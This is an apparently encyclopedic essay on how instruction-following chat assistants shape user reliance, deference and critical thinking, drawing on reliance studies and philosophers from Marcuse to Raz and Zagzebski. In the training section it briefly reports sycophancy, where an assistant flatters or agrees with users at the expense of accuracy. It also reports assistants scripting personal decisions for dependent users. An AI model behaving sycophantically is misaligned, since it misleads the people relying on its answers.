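# How Instruction-Following Interfaces Affect User Deference, Obedience and Critical Thinking

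## What it means to give a machine orders and to follow its answers

An instruction-following interface lets the user state a request in words, which the software then tries to carry out. The best-known examples are chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They take requests typed in ordinary language and return an answer, a draft, a plan or advice, usually in a form ready to use. Earlier software mostly required people to pick from menus or learn a command language with its own spelling and grammar.

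Researchers worry that people who use instruction-following systems come to accept what the machine tells them and do less reasoning of their own. It is not obvious why this should happen, since the user seems to be in charge. The user gives the order, the machine carries it out, and the user may throw the result away. Part of the explanation is that the machine also gives commands to the user.

### Two directions of command

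The user instructs the system with text called a prompt. The system also directs the user through an answer, a recommendation or a navigation instruction. For example, a driver gives a satellite navigation device an order by typing an address, then receives orders from it such as "turn left in 200 metres".

In a chat, a user can quickly go from giving a machine orders to following its answers. In *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?* (2025), a study of how people plan their lives with ChatGPT, one participant asked for a realistic weekly schedule with room for study, fitness, rest and side projects. That request is an instruction to the system. If the reply were a timetable that started with two hours of study at seven on Monday morning, it would be a list of instructions to the user. A user who opened a textbook at seven that Monday would be doing a task they had chosen by following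 steps the system had chosen.

The exchange doesn't have to go that way. Another participant in the same study asked ChatGPT to plan a trip to Japan, then objected that the plan was very general and left out many preferences. ChatGPT asked clarifying questions and then produced a day-by-day itinerary. Several others used the assistant to test their assumptions and hardly used it for planning.

At the extreme, some users hand over nearly every step. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest. Claude gave them word-for-word messages with instructions on timing, such as to wait three or four hours, and they came back for the next instruction. In each round, the user gives Claude an order and then carries out the orders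 in its answer. These cases are rare. The researchers rated fewer than one conversation in a thousand as having a severe risk that the user hands over personal decisions and actions in this way.

Requests that invite some direction are much more common, though hard to count. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a 2025 summary of a study of 1.5 million conversations, classifies 49% of messages as "Asking", where the assistant advises, and 40% as "Doing", where it produces a text, a plan or a program. These categories don't show whether the user is commanding the machine or taking direction from it. Planning falls under "Doing", so the weekly timetable would probably count there, and plenty of people who ask a question ignore the answer.

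### How a language model comes to follow instructions

The software behind a chat assistant is a large language model, a program that predicts text. Developers add instruction-following to it in stages.

They begin with pre-training, in which the model goes through an enormous body of text and repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, gives the example of the words "The study found that", after which a model might assign a probability of 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 5% to "men". Training then adjusts the model's numerical parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to the word that actually came next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for governments, calls the result a base model. A base model continues text and has no particular tendency to follow instructions.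 Given a quiz question, it may well produce another one, because quiz questions often come in lists.

Developers next train the model further on requests paired with good responses. People then rank several answers to the same request, and, as *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains, developers fit a second model to predict those preferences. Its scores serve as the reward in a further round of training. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on this kind of training, Verma (2026) says that examples teach the model form while preferences teach it taste. Verma also describes a newer kind of training in which a program assigns the reward, for instance by running a test on code that the model wrote.

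Developers also write down how they want the assistant to behave. Anthropic describes the values and conduct it intends for Claude in a long document, *Claude's Constitution*, which it says plays a crucial role in training (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026).

One of these stages rewards answers that people like. Whether people like an answer is related to whether it is correct, but they can also like wrong answers. One result is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The machine does comply with the user, but its compliance is also a product of training on what other people approved of.

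### From the teacher's prompt to the user's

*The Prompt as Practice* (Lennon, 2026) traces the word "prompt" through three settings, and the prompt comes from a different source in each. In a classroom, the prompt is the assignment, a question or scenario that the teacher writes and the student responds to. In computing, from the time-sharing systems of the early 1960s onwards, it is the sign a machine displays when it is ready for a person's command, such as the dollar sign in Unix. In a chat assistant, it is the text that the user writes. Lennon points out that a chat window contains two prompts, the blinking cursor that invites the user to type and the text that the user types.

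The chat user is therefore in the teacher's position, setting the assignment and receiving the work. But a teacher normally knows the subject well enough to mark an essay, whereas people often ask an assistant a question because they do not know the answer. Chat also differs from the command line, where someone who types a command to copy a file has specified the result completely and can look to see whether the copy is there. Someone who asks whether a contract is fair has not specified the answer and cannot check it just by looking. People who give an assistant orders can start to follow its answers because they are unable to judge them.

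The user's command is also only part of what the model receives. The interface first joins it to the earlier conversation and to a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer that the user generally cannot see. These instructions set the assistant's role, tone and limits. *From Tokens To Agents* uses "prompt" in a technical sense, to mean all of this text together. Lennon accordingly calls the user the master of an "ostensibly obedient system".

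### The basic terms, told apart on a job offer

People ask assistants about important decisions. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that in roughly 6% of a large sample of conversations, people sought advice on what they personally should do, and that 26% of these conversations concerned work and careers. Suppose a pharmacist has a job offer from a firm in another city and must reply by Friday. She describes the offer to an assistant and asks whether to accept. It replies that she should, because the higher salary more than covers the higher rent.

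If she signs because of that reply, she relies on it. Reliance is a behaviour, acting on a machine's output, whereas trust is an attitude, and each can occur without the other. She may doubt that the assistant knows much about rents and still use its figures because the deadline is tonight. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list saving time and reducing workload among the reasons people rely on a system, apart from trust.

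Compliance is doing what someone or something asks or directs, for whatever reason, so it covers more than reliance does. If the pharmacist had decided to sign before she opened the chat, her signature would still match the advice, and an observer who saw only the transcript and the contract could not tell whether she had relied on it.

Deference means adopting another's judgement in place of one's own because of who or what gave it. She would be deferring if she had concluded that the extra pay was not worth leaving her friends, then dropped that conclusion because she assumed an AI must know better. If the point about rent persuaded her, she would only be changing her mind for a reason. Deference need not be a fault. Sharma and colleagues note that children properly defer to their parents, and on their account the harm depends on whether deferring leaves a person with false beliefs, or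 with judgements and actions at odds with that person's own values.

Obedience is doing something because an authority orders it, and a person can obey without changing their mind. The pharmacist would be obeying if she still thought the move was a mistake but signed because the assistant had told her to. This sounds far-fetched with a chat assistant and a job offer, but less so where software carries an employer's authority, as when a dispatch system sends a courier to the next address.

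Suppose the assistant used the wrong tax rates, and the raise is half of what it stated. If she acts on that figure, she is overrelying, which means acting on a machine's output when it is wrong. Some researchers, including Ibrahim and colleagues, also use the term for handing over a decision that one should have kept. Overreliance does not imply carelessness, since she may have had good reason to believe the figure. Underreliance is the opposite error, disregarding an output that was right.

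She could instead have the assistant work out her take-home pay in both cities, as she might with a spreadsheet, and then weigh the move herself. This is cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head to do mental work. She relies on the assistant for the arithmetic but does not defer to anyone about the job.

Critical thinking means judging claims and arguments by reasons and evidence, and asking whether the question was the right one. In her case, it might mean looking up the rents and noticing that the advice covers only money. It might also mean seeing that "accept or decline" leaves out asking the firm for better terms. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse feared that people would lose this last habit. He used the term technological rationality for reasoning that adjusts efficiently to a technical system and no longer criticises its ends. A lesser failure is automation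 bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of seeking and weighing other information. The pharmacist shows it if she never rings a former colleague who works at the firm, because she already has an answer.

Researchers who study conversations can't see much of this, so they look for scrutiny, the visible checking or challenging of an answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that cites an official notice and says applications close on Friday. A user who asks where the notice says so is checking, one who replies that the notice says Monday is challenging, and one who carries on is accepting. Scrutiny is an imperfect sign of critical thinking, because the user who insists on Monday may be wrong, and a check made outside the chat, like the pharmacist's phone call, would not appear in it.

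### Measuring reliance

Experimenters usually get round part of this problem by having participants answer a question alone, then give a final answer after seeing the machine's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice at the right times, and 20 of them used a procedure of this kind. Because the experimenters know the correct answers, they can count how often participants accepted wrong advice and rejected right advice.

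Neither count is easy to interpret alone, as an invented example shows. Suppose an assistant answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. User X accepts every answer. User Y accepts 60 of the 80 right answers and 6 of the 20 wrong ones. Y works out the other 34 questions alone and gets half of them right.

| | User X | User Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 80 | 60 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 20 | 6 |
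| Questions worked out alone | 0 | 34 |
| Correct when working alone | 0 | 17 |
| Final score | 80 | 77 |

Y accepts 30% of the wrong answers and X accepts all of them, yet X scores higher. If Y gets half right in both parts of the 34, Y gains 7 points over X on the 14 questions where the assistant was wrong but loses 10 on the 20 where it was right. A low rate of overreliance therefore does not show good judgement, since a person can achieve it by rejecting many of the assistant's answers.

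X's score does not show good judgement either, because X exercised none and all 80 points came from the assistant's answers. If the assistant were right only half the time, X would score 50 and Y, with the same habits, would score about 61. They would tie if the assistant were right on roughly 74 questions in 100. Whether Y's caution helps depends on how accurate the assistant is and how well Y does without it.

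Two things lowered Y's score, and *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to separate them. One is following the machine too often or too rarely, and the other is failing to tell its better answers from its worse ones. In the invented case, someone who could always tell right answers from wrong ones would accept all 80 right answers, work out the other 20 alone, get 10 of them right, and score 90. If that person accepted only 66 answers, as Y does, the score would be 83. Y's 13-point shortfall is therefore 7 points from accepting too few answers and 6 from accepting some wrong ones. The published method is more careful than this sketch. It counts reliance only where the person and the machine disagree, and it compares people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information, which is a fairer standard than perfection.

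Y is not unusual. Guo and colleagues cite several studies in which people with AI advice did worse than the AI would have done alone. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with help from two AI systems. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt correct advice, and bad advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. The second figure rose above 10% when both systems gave the same wrong answer, so the balance between the two errors can depend on the advice people receive.

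Cruder measures are even less informative. Eight of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed report how often people's answers agreed with the machine's, but agreement alone cannot distinguish people who followed the advice from those who already held the same view. Two finer rates address this by using the person's first answer. One is the share of questions on which the person switched, out of those the person first got wrong and the machine got right. The other is the share on which the person kept their answer, out of those the person first got right and the machine got wrong. Neither rate can be calculated for the case of X and Y because it includes no first answers.

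All of these measures suit a quiz better than a conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that chat users often don't accept or reject an answer at a single moment, because they ask, read, take a phrase or an idea, and ask again. A user may adopt half of an answer, or the way it frames the problem but none of its conclusions. The pharmacist's question also has no answer key. For cases like hers, the researchers suggest looking at outcomes, such as whether people reached their goals and how they fared. It may then take weeks to judge whether someone relied on the machine too much or too little.

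## The philosophical argument that technology trains people to comply

Long before anyone could type a request to a machine, people worried that convenient machines would make them compliant. Marcuse, who left Germany when the Nazis took power and later settled in the United States, gave the fullest early version of this argument. His *Some Social Implications of Modern Technology* (1941) tried to explain how people who prized independent judgement could give it up without being forced to.

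Marcuse began with an ideal of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, that individuals could find the right way to live through their own thinking and had to reject any belief or custom that did not survive criticism. He thought this ideal suited an economy in which people's achievements were largely their own work. Mechanisation then favoured large firms, which came to dominate the weaker ones, and most people ended up doing tasks that somebody else had designed. They still had to be clever, but the efficient worker's liberty now consisted in selecting "the most adequate means for reaching a goal which he did not set". Marcuse called this kind of reasoning technological rationality.

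### The motorist

Marcuse's example is a man who drives to a distant place. He chooses his route from highway maps, and towns, lakes and mountains become obstacles to go round. Signs draw his attention to scenery and historic sites. Road builders have put the parking spaces where the view is widest, and billboards prompt him to stop for a drink. Marcuse grants that all of this is for the driver's benefit, safety and comfort, and that others have done his thinking for him, "perhaps for the better". A driver who insisted on finding his own viewpoint would probably get a worse one, and would look like a crank.

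According to Marcuse, people who operate machines learn that "obedience to the directions is the only way to obtain desired results".

"Obedience" is a slightly misleading word here, because the driver stops at the viewpoint for the good view, not because an authority ordered him to. In *Marcuse or Habermas*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg (1996) says that political power produces decisions that demand obedience, whereas technology produces "prescriptions", rules of action that demand compliance. Someone who defies a government risks punishment, while someone who drives on the wrong side of the road risks a crash, whether or not the police are watching. The motorist therefore learns compliance, and Marcuse needs a further argument to show that this leads to deference.

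### The argument in steps

Marcuse does not number his premises, but his reasoning has roughly this form:

1. Technical systems reward people for following their directions.
2. Following the directions is reasonable on each occasion.
3. The habits that people form in this way spread to their other judgements.
4. Reason therefore turns from criticism into adjustment.

Whether a system rewards people for following it is an empirical question, and the answer varies by system. Mistakes with a car, a lathe or a command line have immediate consequences. A misspelt command, for example, fails. A chat assistant is more forgiving. It accepts half-formed requests and shows no error message when a user ignores its advice. But it still rewards acceptance, because taking an answer requires no effort and checking it takes time. Its mistakes also take longer to discover, and until then following a wrong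 answer feels the same as following a right one. A driver who takes a wrong turning soon reaches a dead end, but a pharmacist whose assistant estimated her pay using the wrong tax rates may not find out until her first payslip, and only if she remembers the estimate.

The claim that following directions is reasonable rests partly on facts about how often the directions are right, how well the person would do alone and how serious a mistake would be. It also rests on a standard for how a sensible person should act on those facts, and there are good reasons to defer to a source that knows more. Marcuse calls the motorist's attitude "not only perfectly rational but also perfectly reasonable", but he objects to the cumulative effect of such acts.

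Suppose a navigation device saves a driver three minutes on each of 200 trips, or ten hours in total. Because she never learns the streets, she loses an hour on the day the device fails, which still leaves her nine hours ahead. A long series of reasonable acts can therefore make a reasonable policy, even if it erodes some skill. For Marcuse's complaint to hold, the loss must either outweigh the time saved or be of a kind that can't be measured in minutes. He has the second in mind, because he thinks people lose the ability to ask whether the system that serves them so well is the one they should have.

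Marcuse's argument depends mostly on the claim that habits of conformity spread, and this is the claim for which he has the least evidence. He writes that the "mechanics of conformity" pass from technology to the social order and govern offices, schools, assemblies and finally entertainment. To support this, he mostly quotes other writers, such as the economist Thorstein Veblen, who described the factory worker as an attendant whose duty is to keep pace with the machine. The essay includes no comparison between groups such as machinists and farmers to test whether those who work with machines are more docile in settings like town meetings.

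Even if conformity rose along with machinery, the machines need not have caused it. Employers and governments that wanted disciplined people also bought machines. Marcuse partly accepts this. Near the start of the essay, he says the new attitudes were among the causes of the machinery's development, not simply an effect of machinery on its users. That makes his history more believable, but it weakens any prediction about a new device, because people in a society that already rewards compliance may become compliant with or without the device.

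People's habits of compliance may also be specific to a situation. A driver who follows a satnav without thinking may still argue with doctors. To test whether compliance carries over, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use an assistant or go without one, then later compare how the two groups handle a bad instruction in a task unrelated to the assistant.

The last step does not follow from the others alone, because people could follow instructions and still question the purpose of those instructions. Marcuse fills the gap by arguing that the standard of reason changes. Once people call an act rational only when it is efficient, an objection to the system looks irrational whatever its merits. His example is the engineer F. W. Taylor, who promised that "scientific management" would settle every workshop dispute by exact knowledge. By that standard, a worker who objects to the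 pace of the line has to show that another pace would produce more, and the misery caused by the current pace does not count. Marcuse adds that much of the organised opposition changed in the same way, as labour movements grew into mass parties with bureaucracies like those of the firms they opposed.

Whether people have stopped criticising is an empirical question, but it is hard to settle because Marcuse never says how much criticism would prove him wrong.

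### Marcuse's concession

Marcuse wrote, "Technics by itself can promote authoritarianism as well as liberty." He used "technics" to mean the equipment of industry, transport and communication. His example of an efficient economy that served terror was Nazi Germany. But he thought mechanisation could also shorten the working day, make it easier for people to exchange jobs and leave them more of life to shape as they liked. In his view, technics held people back only as part of a social order that kept goods scarce. He did not want people to give up machines, and he distrusted campaigns for the simple life because they taught people to suspect the tools that might free them.

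This concession shifts much of the blame from following directions to the people who write them and their purposes. When an assistant drafts a report in ten minutes, the employee may get a free afternoon or the employer may assign four more reports, even though the employee follows the assistant to the same degree in both cases.

### Comfort and false needs

The motorist of 1941 gets what he wants, and in *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse (1964) examines where such wants come from. He describes life in rich industrial countries as a "comfortable, smooth, reasonable, democratic unfreedom". He argues that powerful interests have implanted false needs in people there, and that these needs keep the existing order going. His examples include most of the common needs to relax, have fun and consume as advertisements suggest. Satisfying these needs may be delightful, which Marcuse considers part of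 the problem because contented people see no reason to look for anything better. He writes that "free election of masters does not abolish the masters or the slaves", and he likewise thinks that a wide choice of products does not make people free.

The book also gives a darker account of people's inner lives than Marcuse gave in 1941, when he described them turning outside rules into self-discipline. By 1964 he doubted that people still had enough of a separate self to do this. He thought they identified with their society immediately, and recognised themselves in their cars, hi-fi sets and kitchen equipment. Someone in that condition does not defer, because they have no contrary judgement to give up.

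By this argument, people who use chat assistants would come to want mainly what the assistants are good at supplying. A user could choose freely between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and write any prompt, yet still ask only for summaries, schedules and help writing emails faster.

It is hard to tell a false need from a true one. Marcuse says that individuals must decide this for themselves, but that we cannot take their answers as their own until they are free. He also denies that any tribunal may decide for them, which leaves nobody able to apply the distinction. If a user reports that an assistant helps her think, a follower of Marcuse can treat her report as another sign that she is not free, so no survey could count against the theory.

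Cressman (2014), in *On Fifty Years of One-Dimensional Man and a Critical Philosophy of Technology*, defends the book but admits that this part comes close to arrogance. He instead asks readers to imagine that nobody wanted a smartphone, a new car or a flat-screen television, and to consider whether individuals or the industrial system would suffer. The test works well for a fourth television, but less well for a phone that keeps someone in touch with her family or an assistant that explains a tenancy agreement to a person who can't afford a lawyer. In those cases, both the customer and the company would lose something.

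The book's success is some evidence against its bleakest claims. Cressman recalls that thousands of student activists knew Marcuse's ideas, and that the Pope and Ronald Reagan, then Governor of California, both publicly condemned him. A society that had nearly lost the ability to criticize should not have produced so many eager readers. But Cressman also says the movement had clearly failed in its ambitions by the 1980s, roughly as Marcuse would have predicted.

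### Habermas and Feenberg on what the machine is to blame for

Jürgen Habermas, a younger philosopher from the same Frankfurt School of social theorists, thought Marcuse had blamed the wrong thing. Marcuse hoped that a freer society would develop a different kind of science and technology. Habermas replied, in words Feenberg quotes, that technology is "a 'project' of the human species as a whole", and so does not belong to one class or period. People have always extended their bodies and minds with one device after another, and any device works only for those who respect how it works. On this view, the compliance the motorist learns is part of using tools in any society.

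Habermas saw the danger in using technical reasoning on questions it cannot answer. Habermas (1968), in *Some Conditions for Revolutionizing Late Capitalist Societies*, separates technical problems, about the best means to a given goal, from practical ones, about the norms people should accept for their life together. Moyer (1992), in *Habermas vs. Marcuse*, illustrates the distinction with a nuclear bomb, since how to make one is a technical question but whether to detonate it is not. Habermas argued that governments had come to treat politics as the technical job of keeping the economy stable, and that public debate about the good life had faded as a result. He credits Marcuse with explaining why people put up with this: "technology and science also take on the role of an ideology".

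Habermas's distinction gives a more precise test than Marcuse's for when compliance does harm. The pharmacist loses nothing important by leaving the arithmetic to an assistant, but she goes wrong if she decides whether to leave her friends just by picking the higher figure. Habermas had the norms of a whole society in mind, so applying his distinction to a private decision stretches it a little. Older tools helped to keep the two questions apart because a calculator could only do the arithmetic, whereas a chat assistant also answers whether she should move, in the same window and the same confident prose.

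Feenberg thinks Habermas conceded too much in treating technology as neutral within its own sphere. Efficiency is always the ratio of outputs to inputs, but someone has to decide what counts as an input. A factory manager who leaves the workers' exhaustion out of the costs will find a punishing production line efficient. Several designs would also often do the job equally well, and the choice between them affects who has power over whom. Feenberg takes an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner, in which the planner Robert Moses specified overpasses on a New York road that were slightly too low for city buses, so poor people who relied on buses could not use the road to reach Long Island's beaches. Historians dispute whether Moses intended this, but the overpasses blocked buses regardless of his intent.

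Feenberg argues, against Marcuse, that better technology does not require a new kind of science. Engineers can apply the principles they already have in other ways, as environmentalists have persuaded them to do. He also finds Marcuse inconsistent, and in *An Ambiguous Critique of Technology* he separates two strands in Marcuse's work. In one, capitalism turns useful technology into a means of control, while in the other, technical reason dominates people by its nature. Changes in ownership and design might solve the first problem but would do little about the second.

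If Feenberg is right, the claim that technology trains people to comply is too broad to be true or false, because some designs may do so and others may not. The same language model could give the pharmacist a verdict, or two columns of figures and a question about what she would miss. Some researchers, including Advait Sarkar, want assistants that challenge their users. Feenberg's view also makes the worry easier to study, since researchers can compare two designs but can't compare technology with its absence.

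### Weizenbaum and ELIZA

Marcuse wrote about machines that people could not talk to. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It picked out key words in what the user typed and, without understanding what they meant, turned the sentence back as a question or a prompt to go on.

People's reactions to ELIZA shocked Weizenbaum. *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a page of lecture notes from the University of St Andrews, lists three: people wanted private conversations with the program, therapists suggested automated therapy, and some people believed that ELIZA had solved the problem of understanding language. The journalist Kelli María Korducki repeats the best-known story, in which Weizenbaum's secretary reportedly asked him to step out so she could talk to ELIZA alone. Weizenbaum later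 wrote that even very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking".

These stories are weaker evidence for deference than people often suppose. ELIZA gave hardly any advice, so there was little to defer to. Wanting privacy does not prove delusion either, since people also want privacy to write a diary. The stories do suggest that people readily credit a program with understanding. Weizenbaum concluded that a simulation of intelligence was enough to fool people, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. If so, this removes one obstacle to deference, because people are more willing to take advice from someone who seems to understand them.

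The lesson is relevant to current systems partly because their makers also chose a chatbot format. *The Limits of Computation*, an article that interprets ChatGPT in light of ELIZA, notes that OpenAI chose a chatbot as the interface to its language model in 2022, probably because the model could take on personas.

The therapists' suggestion may be the most telling reaction. A therapist who thinks a keyword program could do the job must already have a narrow view of it. These therapists had come to see their own work as something a machine could do, and nobody needed to deceive them about the machine for that to happen. This is close to what Marcuse meant by adjustment.

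Weizenbaum developed his response in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). According to the Social Science Research Council (SSRC)'s summary of the book, he accepts that artificial intelligence may be possible but holds that computers should never make important decisions. He distinguishes deciding, a computation that a programmer could in principle automate, from choosing, which comes from judgement and takes in emotions and other things that no calculation covers. He thinks the capacity to choose makes people human, and he argues that computers will always lack compassion and wisdom.

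The argument doesn't depend on computers being bad at their work, so better computers do not refute it. But it has other weaknesses. A language model can write a sensitive paragraph about the friends the pharmacist would leave behind, so readers can no longer tell from the text of an answer whether compassion went into it. Someone could also accept that machines have no compassion and still prefer them for certain decisions, because a tired or prejudiced official has little compassion either. Whether people do better under the machine or the official is a factual question, which the distinction between deciding and choosing does not settle.

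Weizenbaum's rule forbids computers from making choices, but not from giving advice. The user of a chat assistant formally makes every choice, so the rule doesn't help in ordinary cases. It becomes relevant when a person chooses only nominally, like the users in the study by Sharma and colleagues who let Claude script their messages to a romantic interest.

### The master who depends on the servant

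The arguments so far concern people who take directions from machines. Another argument starts with people who give orders, so it fits an instruction-following interface more closely. It comes from a passage in G. W. F. Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) about a lord and a bondsman.

In Hegel's account, two people fight because each wants the other's recognition. One gives in out of fear of death and becomes the other's servant. The lord can then enjoy things without working on them, but he wanted recognition from an equal and gets it only from someone he looks down on. The servant has to master his own impulses and learn how materials behave, and he can see his ability in the things he makes. In the end the lord depends on the servant's work, and the servant has gained a kind of independence.

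The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh applies this to automation in *The tragedy of the master* (2015). He worries that people will remain masters, and that masters are vulnerable because they depend on machines and live at a distance from the work that sustains them. This differs from the common fear that machines will enslave people. He also doubts whether "master" and "slave" are good terms for people and their tools.

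Aviation is the standard example of this dependence. The New Atlantis' *The Tools of Their Tools*, a review of a book by the technology writer Nicholas Carr, recounts the crash of a Bombardier Q400 flying from Newark to Buffalo in February 2009. When a stall warning went off and the autopilot disconnected, the captain pulled back on the controls, which made the stall worse. Carr treats the accident as a sign that automation erodes pilots' skill. One crash cannot establish that, because tired or badly trained pilots make the same mistake.

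A person can depend on someone without deferring to them. A householder who can't repair a boiler depends on the plumber but can still refuse a new boiler and ask for a second quote. To get from dependence to deference, the argument must also show that masters lose the ability to judge the work, as well as the ability to do it. Chat users often can't judge the work to begin with, since they ask about things they don't know. A second opinion from another assistant helps less than one from a second plumber would if the two assistants tend to make the same mistakes.

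The argument from mastery also holds only if the master already had the skill or would have learned it. That is plausible for a pilot or a student learning to write essays, but the pharmacist was never going to become an expert on tax. When she asks an assistant about it, she is probably depending on software instead of an accountant or guesswork, and she may even understand her tax better afterwards.

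### Who sets the goal

An obvious objection to classing chat assistants with Marcuse's highway is that a prompt lets the user set the goal, while a road sign is the same for every driver and can't be asked for something else. Marcuse's efficient worker chose the means to a goal that someone else had set, but the chat user leaves the means to the machine.

The objection has force against the factory, but less against the motorist, who also chose his own destination and even his route. The directions affected smaller choices, such as where he stopped and what he looked at, and an assistant's answer can do the same. The reply to the pharmacist, for instance, turned her question into one about money alone. Feenberg observes that any computer program reflects its designer's conception of the problem it is meant to solve. Each answer in a chat similarly reflects a conception of the user's problem.

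People also discover what they want partly while pursuing a goal. A person who plans a trip to Japan with a guidebook may discover an interest in pottery and rearrange the trip around it. If she asks for a finished itinerary instead, she still sets the initial goal but has fewer chances to change it.

The critic Evgeny Morozov develops this thought in *The AI We Deserve*, an essay in Boston Review (2024). He argues that artificial intelligence is built on a narrow idea of intelligence that came from the offices and armed forces that funded it. The General Problem Solver, a 1957 program, worked best when given a clear goal and fixed rules. Morozov calls this instrumental reason and contrasts it with ecological reason, in which goals emerge as people deal with the things around them. He illustrates ecological reason with an example from Hans Otto Storm, an engineer and novelist, in which a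 Stone Age wanderer with nothing particular in mind notices a stone that would make a spearhead and only then decides to make a spear.

Morozov mostly sees ChatGPT as a way to discover goals rather than carry out fixed ones. While using an AI service to study languages, he noticed a feature and wondered whether he could connect it to two others. He cannot program, so ChatGPT wrote the code, and in less than an afternoon he had an app that produces stories around the words he keeps forgetting. He compares ChatGPT to a workshop where the wanderer can find out what the stone is good for. His experience is a counterexample to the idea that giving orders to a machine narrows people's goals, but he is one confident writer with more than twenty years of language study, and he could recognize a good result.

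Morozov nevertheless reaches a conclusion close to Marcuse's: "The apparent increase in human freedom conceals a deeper unfreedom." His reasons are mainly economic. One of the three services costs $99 a month, the companies have no motive to encourage users to ask less or reuse other people's answers, and the arrangement treats users as separate customers. These are fair complaints about who owns the technology, but they don't show that users defer to it. Someone who can't judge a contract would also be unable to judge the assistant's opinion of it, even if a public body offered the assistant for free.

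Morozov prefers a political remedy, but one of his examples also suggests that a machine could give a different kind of answer. In the 1970s the Argentine scientist Oscar Varsavsky wanted to use computers to model several styles of national development, which he called names such as "authoritarian", "company-centric" and "creative". Citizens would see the likely consequences and costs of each and choose between them. The computer would do a great deal of work without telling anyone what to do. But the people who built the model would still decide which options to include, and most citizens could no more check the calculations than the pharmacist can check her tax.

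## When it is reasonable to accept a machine's answer

A person may be right to accept an answer they cannot check, as people do with doses from doctors and tax figures from accountants. This practice has long had critics, the best known of whom wrote before machines could answer questions.

In *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), Immanuel Kant complained that most people gladly stay immature for life, by which he meant unable to use their own understanding without someone else's guidance. Such a person relies on a book for understanding, a spiritual adviser for conscience and a doctor to judge his diet, and concludes, "I need not think, so long as I can pay." A subscription to a chat assistant would serve the same purpose.

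Kant calls immaturity self-incurred only when it comes from a lack of courage and resolution, so his complaint does not cover someone who asks about tax because he doesn't understand it. Kant also lets people comply while they go on judging. An officer must carry out an order on duty, and a citizen must pay his taxes, but both may publish their objections afterwards. Kant does not offer a test for when it is sensible to rely on someone else's understanding.

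### Raz's test

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz (2006) asks what could justify a person in subjecting her will to someone else's. His answer, which he calls the service conception, is that an authority must serve the people it directs. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out its two main conditions. First, the person must act better, by the reasons she already has, if she tries to follow the authority than if she tries to follow those reasons directly. Second, acting well in the matter must be more important than deciding for herself.

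When both conditions hold, the authority's directive replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons it was meant to take into account. Placani gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who wants the marina to run well and has no strong feelings about the toys should follow the rule without reconsidering it each time, because the board has supposedly weighed the arguments already.

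Suppose a person makes more mistakes than an authority on some range of questions and has no other information. Raz argued that she can match the authority's accuracy only by following it every time (quoted in Lackey 2018, *Experts and Peer Disagreement*). If she gives its view extra weight but still counts her own, she will sometimes side with the authority and err as rarely as it does. At other times her own view will still win, and she will err as often as she did before.

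The philosopher Linda Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats learn to pick green every time, so they are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green about 75% of the time, and if their guesses are otherwise random, they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Robert Paul Wolff, a philosophical anarchist, argued that everyone has a duty to act on their own moral assessment, so nobody should ever obey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) gives one reply, which is that a person can use her own judgement to decide whom to follow. For example, a driver with a poor sense of direction uses good judgement when she turns on the satnav.

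The condition about deciding for oneself partly allows for Wolff's worry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of government psychologists who could direct a man to better friendships than he would find alone, though it might still be better for him to choose his own friends. The pharmacist with the job offer could say the same about deciding whether to leave her job, even if an assistant were better at predicting where she would be happy.

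### From following orders to believing answers

Raz was mainly concerned with action, whereas most chat answers give the user only something to believe. Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) extends his account to belief. According to Baril's review of the book, Zagzebski holds that the fact that an authority believes something replaces a person's other reasons on the question rather than adding to them. The person still has those reasons but no longer weighs them. She is justified in this if she conscientiously judges that believing the authority will serve her better than working the matter out herself.

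Zagzebski counts thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, so an authority does not have to be human. But when people believe something because they were told it, she also requires that they trust both the speaker's sincerity and accuracy.

Lackey thinks this account goes badly wrong when an authority says something terrible. A churchgoer who regards her pastor as an authority on morals might hear from him that women are morally inferior to men. If his word has replaced all her evidence, she has no grounds left for finding the claim outrageous. Zagzebski answers that people can stop regarding someone as an authority, as a patient surely would if a doctor prescribed 4,000 pills an hour. Lackey replies that the patient can notice the absurdity only by comparing the prescription with what she already knows, which is just weighing evidence. Someone who follows an authority for years also has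 no need to gather evidence or hear opposing views, so if she ever loses faith in that authority, she has very little else to base her beliefs on.

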